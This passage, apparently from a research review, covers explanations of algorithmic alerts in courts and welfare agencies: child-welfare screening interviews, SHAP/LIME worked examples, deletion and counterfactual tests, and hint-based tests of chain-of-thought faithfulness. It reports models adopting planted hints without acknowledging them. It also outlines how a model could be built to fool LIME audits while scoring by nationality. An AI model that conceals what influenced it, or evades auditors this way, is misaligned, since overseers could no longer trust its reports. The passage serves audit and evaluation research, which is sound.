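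Judges may also be unaware of what influenced their reasoning. A judge who saw a high risk score before reading the file can sincerely write that the score played no part, even if it influenced the decision. If a clerk acted on an alert before the case reached a judge, for example by rejecting a filing, there may be no judgment in which to disclose the alert.

Brazil's Resolution 615 partly addresses this problem when judges draft text with generative AI. The judge may decide whether to mention the software in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use. An auditor can then study how judges use the software without relying on what they remember or choose to report. A litigant, who has only the decision, may still not know that the judge used the software, and so may not know to ask about it.

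## Interviews and surveys: what judges, caseworkers and lawyers ask for

Researchers have also asked people in courts and public agencies what they want to know about such software. The most detailed answers come from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff had used a risk score for about five years. In interviews, judges talked far more about generative AI, the kind that writes text, than about alerts.

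### A hotline where staff had to guess

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener gathers information, runs the tool and recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor then decides. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A score of 18 or above works as an alert that is hard to ignore, because a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation must go through an override procedure.

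Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors over about 37 hours. Most of these workers knew very little about how the county's screening tool worked or what data it used. The screen showed only a number or a message that the case had to be screened in or out, and one call screener asked the interviewer what the tool took into account. The county had published documentation online but told its staff little, because the designers feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

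The county's secrecy did not stop staff from experimenting with the tool. Call screeners bet informally on what the score would be and discussed the surprising ones. Some ran the tool twice, once with a family member's records and once without. If the score fell from 19 to 12 when they left out the father, for example, they would have their own counterfactual explanation, that without his records there would have been no mandatory alert. As a result of experimenting, staff often predicted the score accurately, but many scores still surprised them and they could not explain them.

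To decide whether to follow a score, the staff relied mainly on information the tool did not have. In one case, they overrode a high score because the tool had apparently counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but they sent the case for investigation because of worrying allegations about a visiting relative. Repeated reports raise the score, but call screeners sometimes concluded from their phone calls that two parents were simply reporting each other.

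### What the call screeners wanted on the screen

In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) asked 12 of the same 13 people about ten ideas for redesigning the tool, though not everyone saw every idea. Six of eight thought it would help to see which factors the tool had and had not considered. Six of seven found some value in a prompt about factors they might have missed. All eight who saw a version that let them add or remove factors and recalculate the score expected it to be useful.

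As well as a list of factors, staff wanted to know how much each one counted and to see the records behind it. One supervisor asked how much weight the tool gave to a family's income. A call screener who was shown the example "fourth referral" asked what was in the report, since all four referrals might concern the same harmless incident. Feature attribution shows how much each factor counted but doesn't show the underlying records, so a caseworker would also need a link from each factor to the file.

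Some of the disagreement between staff and software also arose because they were assessing different kinds of risk, as all five people the researchers asked about it agreed. Staff wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, while the tool estimated the chance of removal over two years. Explaining the factors in a single case would not resolve that difference, but a clear general explanation of what the score predicts would at least show staff why a child who seems safe can have a score of 19.

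An earlier MIT project began with a similar problem. Its researchers watched teams of child-welfare screeners spend about ten minutes on each case, most of it discussing risk factors, MIT News reported in 2021. The researchers built a display with coloured bars showing how far each factor raised or lowered the score. More than 90% of the screeners found it useful, according to Healthcare IT News, and it generally increased their trust in the predictions. The screeners disliked a display that compared the case with similar past ones. Many of the Allegheny staff were also uneasy about judging a family by what had happened to others, although one call screener wanted to see the outcomes of similar cases. Judges might react differently, because they are used to relying on precedent.

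Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* summarises a later evaluation of the county's tool. Call screeners' decisions followed the predicted risk more closely than before the tool was introduced, and staff regarded the score as extra information. This is evidence that they use the score, but not that they understand it any better. The county also says that people must clearly explain the complexities of such models to everyone involved, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier policy of telling staff little.

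### What judges have said, mostly about generative AI

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges. Five sat in the Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in a county court. The researchers prepared questions about the judges' daily work, the benefits and risks of AI, and the tasks that people should keep, but none about alerts or explanations. Their later book chapter, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, draws on the same focus groups, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

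Some of the judges' remarks still apply to alerts. Several had asked a chatbot about cases they knew well and got plausible but badly wrong answers. One thought AI might become useful for legal research if it cross-referenced everything, so that a judge could immediately see that a source was genuine. Another said that even when an assistant has prepared a chronology, "I will go to the individual documents". A judge who does this would want a late-appeal alert to link to the service log and the filing receipt, and would have little use for a fluent paragraph of reasons.

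The judges also described a few uses of AI that resemble alerts, such as reminding them of a point they had overlooked or telling them that Parliament had repealed a provision before the events in the case. A judge could quickly check a repeal alert if it gave the repealing statute and its date. Mistakes about extensions of time are easier to correct than a wrongly rejected appeal, and one judge was happy to leave extensions to AI because "if it goes wrong, it's reversible".

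In a comment that appears only in the chapter, a judge objected that AI works "on a sort of predictive basis" and does not reason in the way a judgment requires. The judge was talking about software that writes, but the objection also applies to a warning that a draft departs from past judgments. A judge who sees such a warning learns what other courts have usually done but still needs a legal reason to do the same.

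In the United States, NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. The interviewers chose early adopters, and all 13 used generative AI. All insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". They valued the software most for administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches, and nearly all worried about invented cases, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The interviews offer little evidence about when judges would start to ignore alerts, because judges choose when to open these tools, whereas alerts arrive unrequested.

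Early adopters are also unusual. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of these, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only six (5.4%) did so every day, and 43 never did. Random sampling avoids hand-picking enthusiasts, but only 22.3% of the judges responded, and they may differ from those who did not.

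### Legal experts look at a refused loan

Lawyers have commented on explanations more directly. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues contacted about thirty experts in European data protection law and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The participants answered the questionnaire as if they were in-house lawyers at a bank whose software had refused a customer a loan. The case was invented, but the researchers trained a real model on German credit data and generated the explanations with widely available methods.

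Every participant saw a general explanation, a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall. Each also saw two of three specific explanations, which were made with different methods. SHAP showed how much each of the customer's details contributed to the decision. DiCE listed changes to those details that would have led to approval. LORE gave the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have produced the opposite result.

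The experts found most of this hard to understand and incomplete. They liked the overall chart least, because it contained nothing about the customer. Several asked for plain text alongside or instead of the charts. One interviewee said the pictures were unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two". In the interviews, two participants also wanted the bank to justify the decision by showing that deciding this way was lawful.

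They found the specific explanations more useful. One said the list of changes would let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly, and a small majority thought it would help customers contest the refusal. Another said the feature attribution would let customers contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further.

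The researchers presented the refusals of two customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had rated wrongly. The experts asked for much the same information in both cases, which is sensible because a real customer would not know whether her rating was correct. But the study did not test whether any of the explanations would help someone discover the mistake. Nine questionnaires are too few to rank the methods, and only four participants had seen LORE. A lawyer advising the bank might also care about different things from one acting for the customer.

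### A fraud flag seen from both sides

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or challenge a decision, into groups they devised. They then read about the fraud-detection algorithm used by the French family benefits agency, CAF, and discussed it from the perspectives of the agency and a fictional claimant flagged by the algorithm.

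From these conversations, the researchers distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative ones, which justify its use. If the agency told the claimant, "Your income changed three times this year, which raised your score," it would be describing the system without telling her what justifies treating an unstable income as grounds for suspicion. As one expert put it, a description does not show that the decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

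The distinction matters less when an alert applies a legal deadline, such as a 30-day limit. Stating the correct rule also justifies the alert, because a legislature or court adopted that rule. The weight that a statistical model gives to an unstable income has no such legal source, so a claimant who objects to it needs a policy argument. Several of the experts suggested that she may get further in a collective challenge than alone.

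The experts thought explanations would achieve little where a system is meant to punish people, where it singles out vulnerable groups, or where claimants have no accessible way to complain outside court. One predicted that agencies that explained their decisions properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". That would be a burden, but if most of an agency's flags are wrong, it may need a large number of challenges to find out.

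All of these views come from specialists, some of whom the researchers found through their own networks. The claimant in the study was fictional.

### Asking for an explanation and benefiting from one

People may ask for explanations that do not improve their decisions. The screeners in the MIT project wanted information that would reconcile their view with the model's output or confirm their intuition. Confirmation will make a caseworker feel more certain, whether or not the intuition was right. Although 90% of the screeners liked the coloured bars, their approval is therefore weak evidence that the bars helped them.

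Staff can also catch errors without the explanations they ask for. In an earlier analysis of Allegheny's records, which Kawakami and colleagues discuss, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that call screeners reliably overrode erroneous scores even though the screen gave no reasons. The interviews suggest that they could do this because they knew facts about the case, such as the father being in jail. Better access to such facts might therefore help them more than a better explanation of the score.

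Some users may want explanations more to protect themselves at work than to understand the tool. Allegheny staff felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often, and one supervisor said that seeing which factors had counted could help justify departing from the score. An explanation would protect her even if it never changed her mind. Interviewees will answer "yes" to "Would this be helpful?" whether they want an explanation for protection or to help them decide.

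Few of the people researchers have questioned worked with an alert or score every day. The exceptions include the Allegheny staff, the MIT screeners and the users of Insight, who answered a survey about its alerts. The UK judges and the data protection lawyers were largely imagining how they would react. Even in studies of real users, recruitment can bias the findings. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers interviewed 20 staff, including caseworkers, supervisors and data specialists, and looked for people who regularly attended the meetings they had observed. This approach might miss staff who had quietly stopped paying attention to the algorithms.

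The UK judges also saw a need for evidence of how AI assistance affects decisions. One imagined giving it to a random half of judges and comparing how often each half's decisions went to appeal. Another participant objected that this would take "500 years to generate enough data".

### Needs by role

The people in these studies asked different questions because their jobs differed. The table restates what they said as questions about an alert. Where nobody from a group took part, the question is based on the group's task or on what others said on its behalf.

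| Role | Question about the alert | Explanation that answers it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | What is this based on, and can I check it? | Data and their source, with a link to the document or precedent | Judges talking about generative AI |
| Clerk | Which rule and which dates did the software use? | Rule applied, data and calculation | Inferred from the clerk's task |
| Caseworker | Why does it disagree with me, and what does it not know? | Feature attribution with the records behind it, a list of missing information, and a counterfactual | Call screeners talking about a score in daily use |
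| Lawyer | Was it lawful to count this, and what can my client contest? | Specific explanation in plain text, with a general explanation and a legal justification | Legal experts judging explanations of an invented loan refusal |
| Litigant | Which of my details are wrong, and who can correct them? | Data and their source, a counterfactual, and the name of an office that can correct the record | Experts discussing customers and claimants |

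The caseworker's question makes sense only if the caseworker already has an opinion. In Allegheny, call screeners gather their information before they run the tool, so they can notice when they disagree with its result and ask about it. A clerk who sees "Appeal filed late" before opening the file has no opinion to compare it with. The alert should show that clerk the two dates immediately, because the clerk may never doubt the alert and so never click "Why?".

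One explanation can rarely serve everyone. A lawyer needs more detail than a clerk with a full queue has time to read, and the experts in the loan study noticed the same conflict between completeness and clarity. One of them proposed layers, with a short statement first and more detail for those who ask. In the late-appeal case, the first layer could show the rule and the two dates, the second could link to the service log and the website's receipt, and the third could give the general account of testing and errors that a lawyer would look for.

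None of the questions in the table is about how often the alert is wrong. One call screener came close, wanting to see the outcomes of similar past cases to judge how far to trust the score. People thinking about a single case naturally ask for reasons, and may not think to ask for an error rate nobody has shown them. A court that designed its alerts only from interviews could easily leave out that one in four late-appeal alerts had been wrong.

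The row for litigants depends most on other people's guesses. Experiments can test whether explanations make litigants trust a court more, but the experts on the French case were more concerned with practical help. One said of the right to contest that "you cannot even exercise [it] properly without assistance".

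## Technical tests of whether explanations are true

The child-welfare screeners who liked their coloured bars could not tell whether the bars matched what the model had done. Researchers can test this without users, usually by changing the input and checking how the output changes. How much they need to test depends on how the software produces its explanations.

### When the explanation is the calculation

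Suppose a benefits agency uses a logistic model to decide which claims to flag with "Check this claim". The model adds up a few weighted facts and converts the total, *z*, into a probability, *p*, that the claim contains an error:

*z* = −3 + 0.6 × (income changes in the past year) + 1.5 × (address mismatch) + 0.05 × (months since the last review)

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Address mismatch is 1 if the claimant's address differs from the one in tax records and 0 otherwise. The agency flags a claim when *p* is above 0.5.

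One claimant has had three income changes and an address mismatch, and her last review was ten months ago. Her total is −3 + 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.8, so *p* is 0.69 and the agency flags her claim. The screen can show the caseworker the four numbers added here, which are a faithful explanation because they are the calculation itself. The caseworker can also work out which changes would have prevented the flag. Without the mismatch, *p* would be 0.33, too low for a flag. With two income changes instead of three, it would be 0.55, and the claim would still be flagged.

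The claimant can still dispute the data or the weights, but nobody has to test whether the explanation matches the model.

Even when a model is readable, its explanation can be incomplete if the software simplifies it for the reader. *Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts judgments by area of law using decision trees, which apply a series of tests such as whether a string of letters appears more than a set number of times. The software follows the path through the tree and lists the relevant terms in a sentence. It lists only terms that appeared often enough to pass a test, so the reader doesn't find out when a judgment was put in a category partly because a word was missing. The software also drops strings shorter than four letters and guesses the full word behind longer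 ones, turning "hipotec" into "hipotecario" (mortgage-related).

### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

Larger models have no short sum to display, so developers construct one. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs and the winnings are its score. The share of input *i* is

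φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the inputs in *S*. In other words, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score rises when *i* joins, and takes the average.

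Take an opaque model with two inputs, and let an ordinary claim have a stable income and a matching address.

| Unstable income | Address mismatch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

For a claim with both features, unstable income adds 0.20 if it is included first and 0.60 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The address mismatch adds 0.10 or 0.50, so its share is 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.70, the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.10.

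A caseworker could easily misread these shares. The address mismatch has a share of 0.30, but correcting the address would lower the score by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30. The shares also depend on what the software treats as an ordinary claim. If it compares this claimant only with people who have recently moved and all have a mismatch, the address has a share of zero and unstable income has a share of 0.60. Both calculations are correct, so an agency that wanted to play down the role of addresses could choose the second comparison without stating anything false.

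### LIME: a simple model of a complicated one

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs them through the opaque model. For a text, it deletes different words from each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, counting copies more heavily if they resemble the original, and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

The four scores above show how much the explanation depends on the software's settings. If all four count equally, the best-fitting simple sum gives unstable income a weight of 0.40 and the address 0.30, but it predicts a score of 0.70 for the flagged claim instead of the real 0.80. If the software ignores the copy in which both features have changed, the weights become 0.60 and 0.50. Metikoš and van Domselaar call this the "Rashomon effect", in which one opaque model yields several plausible explanations that contradict each other. They also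 cite Rudin's suggestion that such explanations would be better called "approximations".

LIME's altered copies of a claim often contain impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old who has drawn a pension for ten years. A developer who wanted to hide what a model does could program the system to recognise these copies and score them by a harmless rule, while scoring real claims by nationality. LIME would then report the harmless rule. Versions of SHAP that mix inputs from different claims have the same weakness. An inspector would do better to take real claims, change only the nationality and compare the scores.

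### Deletion tests on human-rights judgments

For text, researchers commonly test an attribution by deleting the words it rates as important. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two such measures. Sufficiency is high if the important passages alone reproduce the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if the prediction collapses without them. With *p* now standing for the model's confidence in its original prediction:

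sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(passages only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(text without passages))

Suppose a model given the full text of a case is 90% confident that a court will find a violation. Its confidence is 80% when given only the passages in the explanation, 70% when given the text without them, and 50% when given a blank page. Replacing the full text with a blank page lowers confidence by 40 points. With the passages alone, confidence is 30 points higher than with a blank page, so the scaled sufficiency is 30/40, or 0.75. Deleting the passages from the full text lowers confidence by 20 points, so the scaled comprehensiveness is 20/40, or 0.50.

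*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) applies these scaled measures to a model that predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. The paper compares LIME and other attribution methods with two methods that extract whole snippets, MaRC and ISR. MaRC learns which words it can hide without changing the prediction. ISR tries several attribution methods on each document and keeps the selection whose removal changes the output most. The last column gives the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, after deleting the words each method marked as important. The score on the full text was 0.77, and a lower score after deletion means that the method found words the predictions depended on.

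| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

LIME did hardly better than random words on the first two measures but did best in the last column. MaRC's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its developers designed it to find passages that are sufficient and comprehensive. The result for random words suggests that part of any drop comes from feeding the model damaged text. When the researchers retrained the model on the shortened texts to correct for this, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither came first.

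The team also had a lawyer mark the passages that supported a violation in ten cases. A second lawyer, who saw only the extracts, judged whether they supported that outcome and were enough to reach it. ISR's extracts failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or part of a date. The first lawyer had chosen fewer, longer passages, often whole paragraphs.

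MaRC's explanations may have been bad, but if the scraps it picked out really did drive the predictions, the explanations were accurate and the lawyers were rejecting the model. Ten cases and one judging lawyer are too few to tell which. Any comparison between lawyers' marks and a model's has the same problem, and sometimes the lawyers and the model don't even work from the same material. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), legal annotators marked the parts of the facts that supported or opposed the outcome after reading the whole judgment, while the models received only the facts.

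### Counterfactuals can be checked by running them

Software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest input change that reverses the output. In the logistic example, either removing the claimant's address mismatch or cutting her income changes from three to one would reverse the output. The developer's choice of distance measure determines which change counts as smaller.

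Anyone with access to the system can test such a statement by making the change and running the case again. This is also a good test of whether a model responds to legally relevant facts. For *JPO* (2026), on predicting criminal judgments, lawyers changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 cases. The developers had found that another model, when allowed to write training explanations without restrictions, worked backwards from the known verdict. A model trained on such explanations was markedly less likely to change its prediction as the law would require than one trained on explanations that had to reason forwards to the verdict.

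Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the same idea to grade explanations of language models. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, so the names had caused the error. They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped an AI agent predict the effect of such edits. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone, although the same kinds of tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models in earlier studies.

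As Karvonen and colleagues point out, someone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. A court that doubted an alert could do this, but a litigant usually can't and has to rely on the explanation.

### Do language models state what influenced them?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. It was 53.9% when the hint claimed that a professor favoured the answer, and 35.5% when it claimed that the model had given that answer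 before. The lower rate is worrying for benefits work, since a claimant's file often contains an earlier refusal.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the responses. Scoring the same responses with a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues, who used less explicit hints and different scoring, had reported 39% in 2025.

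Young found, by a rough keyword count, that the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what a user would normally read. Some companies don't release the reasoning at all. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, the provider of a closed model charged for a substantial amount of hidden reasoning that it never returned. A court that bought such a system would not have the text most likely to show what influenced the answer.

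However, mentioning a hint is different from using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention one only when checking an answer it has already reached. A hint might also influence many small steps without appearing in the text. *Thought Branches* (2025) investigates this by rerunning a model from different points in its reasoning to find where the hint takes effect. Hint tests therefore measure whether a model discloses one planted influence, but they don't show what share of its reasoning is true.

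Another approach is to remove one reasoning step at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of steps mattered in general-purpose models. In o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% of steps mattered on five of six tasks. A low figure does not prove that the stated reasoning is fake, because if two steps each support the answer, removing either one changes nothing.

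### Naming the right law without depending on it

Legal reasons name an authority, so researchers can test directly whether a model applied it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and swapped the legal question. They might ask a model whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then ask the same about Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the article it names should often reach different verdicts.

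Seven models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their responses across four sets of legal tasks. The verdict changed when the authority did in 30% to 77% of human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43% to 50% of contract cases. In a task about US precedents, the selected holding changed in at most 22% of cases.

Some of these unchanged verdicts may be correct, because the same facts can violate two articles or neither. In the precedent task, the researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, so a careful lawyer might also have picked the same holding. The samples were small, with 30 cases for each model and pair of authorities, and the models were far from the strongest available in 2026. However, on one pair of articles, rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. A citation in a draft is still useful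 to a judge, who can look it up, but it is weak evidence of why the software reached its result.

Lawyers' ratings cannot show whether an explanation is true, because an explanation could get full marks for reasons that had no effect on the model's prediction. For *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts Indian appeal judgments, three practising advocates rated explanations for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked the material together.

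The reasons people give do not always pass such tests either. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had US federal judges decide a war-crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed. This had a large effect on the judges' decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT and compared the written reasons. The judges, a group of students and GPT all failed to mention sympathy. The judges' silence supports Zerilli and colleagues' point about a double standard, but it also shows that only an experiment could have revealed the influence, since it did not appear in the written reasons.

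### ADELE and INACIA

ADELE, the pilot tool for Italian and Bulgarian judges, avoids giving unfaithful reasons by giving no reasons for its prediction in an individual case. *Demo Version of the Pilot Tool* (Konstantinov, Bozhanova and Kachoreva, 2022) describes how the prediction function was meant to work. The user enters a party's request with its claims and arguments, and the tool returns "Uphold" or "Reject" with a confidence score. At that stage the function was a mock-up based on experiments with Italian VAT cases, in which the reported models scored between 0.64 and 0.72. Prediction was easier in those experiments than it would be in real use, because they took the parties' arguments from the court's own account of the case.

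INACIA is a system for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which investigates the misuse of federal money. Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues (2024), in *INACIA*, describe two ways it produces reasons. To assess whether a complaint is admissible or legally well founded, its language model searches the file and the law, then writes a paragraph of reasons before giving its conclusion. To assess whether delay would be dangerous, the system applies a fixed rule, under which there is no danger if a contract is already in force or something has halted the contracting process. The language model finds these facts in the documents, the system applies the rule, and the model then drafts the text.

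The second design is easier to check, even though the model writes the text afterwards. An auditor who reads "no danger in delay, because the contract is already active" can open the contract and see whether the model misread it. The rule guarantees that an active contract leads to the result "no danger in delay".

In a sample of the first kind, a complaint alleges that an environmental agency accepted a bidder without a required bankruptcy certificate. INACIA's explanation lists this and other alleged irregularities, along with what they could mean if confirmed (financial loss, restricted competition, poor performance or fraud), and concludes that the complaint is of public interest. The explanation reads well, but its list of possible harms would fit almost any complaint about public purchasing. Pereira and colleagues say that auditors can follow this reasoning to understand the system's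 decision. Their evaluation compares INACIA's recommendations with those of human auditors, with averages of 0.59 and 0.40 on two measures of overlap, so it doesn't test that claim.

The court could run a basic test by deleting the allegation about the certificate, running the case again and checking whether the conclusion changed. INACIA handles a case in under 20 minutes for about $10. Because the output can vary by chance, the court would need to run each case several times, but auditors would learn much more from a few dozen cases tested this way than from the fluency of the paragraph.

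### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

If people can understand a points table without a separate explanation, courts need a good reason to use anything else. The usual reason is accuracy. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that complex models may find patterns that people would miss, and the table of scores above gives an example. Neither unstable income nor an address mismatch raises the score much alone, but together they raise it to 0.80. Adding separate points for each feature cannot reproduce this exactly. An analyst who noticed the pattern could add a third line to the points table, worth 0.40 when both features are present, without losing accuracy. But with 200 inputs, there are 19,900 pairs to check, so an analyst could miss such a pattern.

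Several legal classifiers have performed well using more readable methods. González-González and colleagues report accuracy well above 90% for their Spanish classifier, though sorting judgments by area of law is easier than predicting who wins. In the ADELE experiments, a model that used only weighted word frequencies scored 0.69, and one that used a neural network's representation of the text scored 0.68 on a slightly different set of cases. Developers could read the first model's weights directly.

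In *The Role of Conceptual Modeling in Explainable AI*, Bragilovski, Erza and colleagues tested software meant to help Israeli lawyers find similar sentencing cases involving weapons. Three district attorneys first listed what makes two cases alike, such as the type of weapon, whether it was loaded and what it was for. Software that compared cases on these points scored 10.0% higher in F1 than black-box alternatives, which matched cases by similar wording rather than by facts that matter in sentencing.

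But the Israeli system is only partly readable, because it uses a language model to extract those facts from the judgments. Limiting the opaque model to this step may be the best answer to the supposed trade-off for many alerts, because software needs such a model to read free text but much less often to decide what follows from the facts. A lawyer can check each extracted fact against the judgment.

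### True explanations that do not help

No clerk took part in any of these tests. A deletion test measures whether the model's output changes, but a clerk who sees the alert "Appeal filed late" needs to know whether the appeal was late. An explanation such as "Days elapsed: 34; contribution to score: +2.1" could be perfectly faithful and still not show the clerk that the software had counted to the date of acceptance instead of the date of receipt. In the human-rights study, ISR returned 25 fragments for a single case about a Moscow flat, including "for the flat" and "on appeal". Even if all of them influenced the prediction, a clerk could not use the list.

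An unfaithful explanation can be more useful than a faithful one. If a language model wrote "the website receipt is dated 8 June", the clerk might open the receipt to check, see 4 June and accept the appeal, even if the receipt played no part in the alert.

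## Experiments with people who must act on the alert

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation makes a clerk open the receipt. Researchers have run many experiments on AI advice, often with members of the public recruited online. On average, people who got an explanation with the AI's advice were only very slightly more accurate than people who got the advice alone. The effect can be larger in some settings and may depend on whether people ever find out when the AI was wrong.

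### Separating the explanation from the advice

A good experiment needs at least three groups: one that decides unaided, one that sees the AI's output, and one that sees the same output with an explanation. Without the second group, researchers cannot tell whether people did better because of the explanation or because of the advice. They also need to score decisions separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, since an explanation should make people more likely to follow the AI when it is right and less likely when it is wrong.

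Suppose clerks review 200 appeals that software has flagged as late, of which 150 really are late. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | File only | File and alert | File, alert and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late appeals rejected (of 150) | 110 | 120 | 135 |
| Timely appeals rejected (of 50) | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Agreement with the alert | 62.5% | 70% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.5% | 75% | 75% |

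The explanation raises agreement by 15 points but leaves overall accuracy unchanged, because clerks reject 15 more late appeals and 15 more timely ones. Rejecting a timely appeal is the more serious error, because the litigant may lose her case, whereas the other side can still object to a late appeal that a clerk lets through. Researchers would miss this harm if they measured only agreement or overall accuracy, and agreement alone would make the explanation look successful.

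In general, let *p* be the share of alerts that are right. If an explanation makes clerks follow right alerts more often by *x* percentage points and wrong alerts more often by *y* points, then

change in accuracy = *px* − (1 − *p*)*y*.

Here the change in accuracy is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. If *x* and *y* are equal, as when an explanation makes people more likely to follow any alert, right or wrong, accuracy rises whenever more than half of the alerts are right. It would fall with the draft-checking software described earlier, because only 47% of that software's alerts were right.

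The table leaves out appeals that had no alert. An experiment should include some late appeals that the software failed to flag, because clerks may check less carefully when they expect the software to alert them.

### The average effect is close to zero

In a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no decisions, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) provides the most direct estimate. People with explained AI advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help, but only 0.09 better than people who had AI advice without an explanation. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, the 0.09 improvement would be 0.9 percentage points.

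Even this estimate may be too high. The studies with the soundest methods gave an estimate of 0.05, which was not statistically significant, while the weakest studies gave 0.28. When Haag left out the weakest ones, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2022, found a similarly small effect from only nine articles, so the larger body of later work has not changed the estimate much.

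No kind of explanation was clearly better than the others. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these estimates were too uncertain to rank the three. The experiments tested whether people could classify cases correctly, which is closer to what a caseworker does than to what a claimant does when contesting a decision.

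A small average effect can also hide effects that cancel out. Haag measured overall accuracy, so an explanation like the one in the invented table would appear to have no effect, even though it changed 30 decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. This is awkward for agencies that add a human reviewer to accurate software as a safeguard, because the reviewer may overrule the software when it is right. The agency may have other reasons to keep the reviewer, such as having someone who can hear the claimant's objection.

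### Learning when the software is wrong

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, think these results are partly due to how researchers design experiments. They re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

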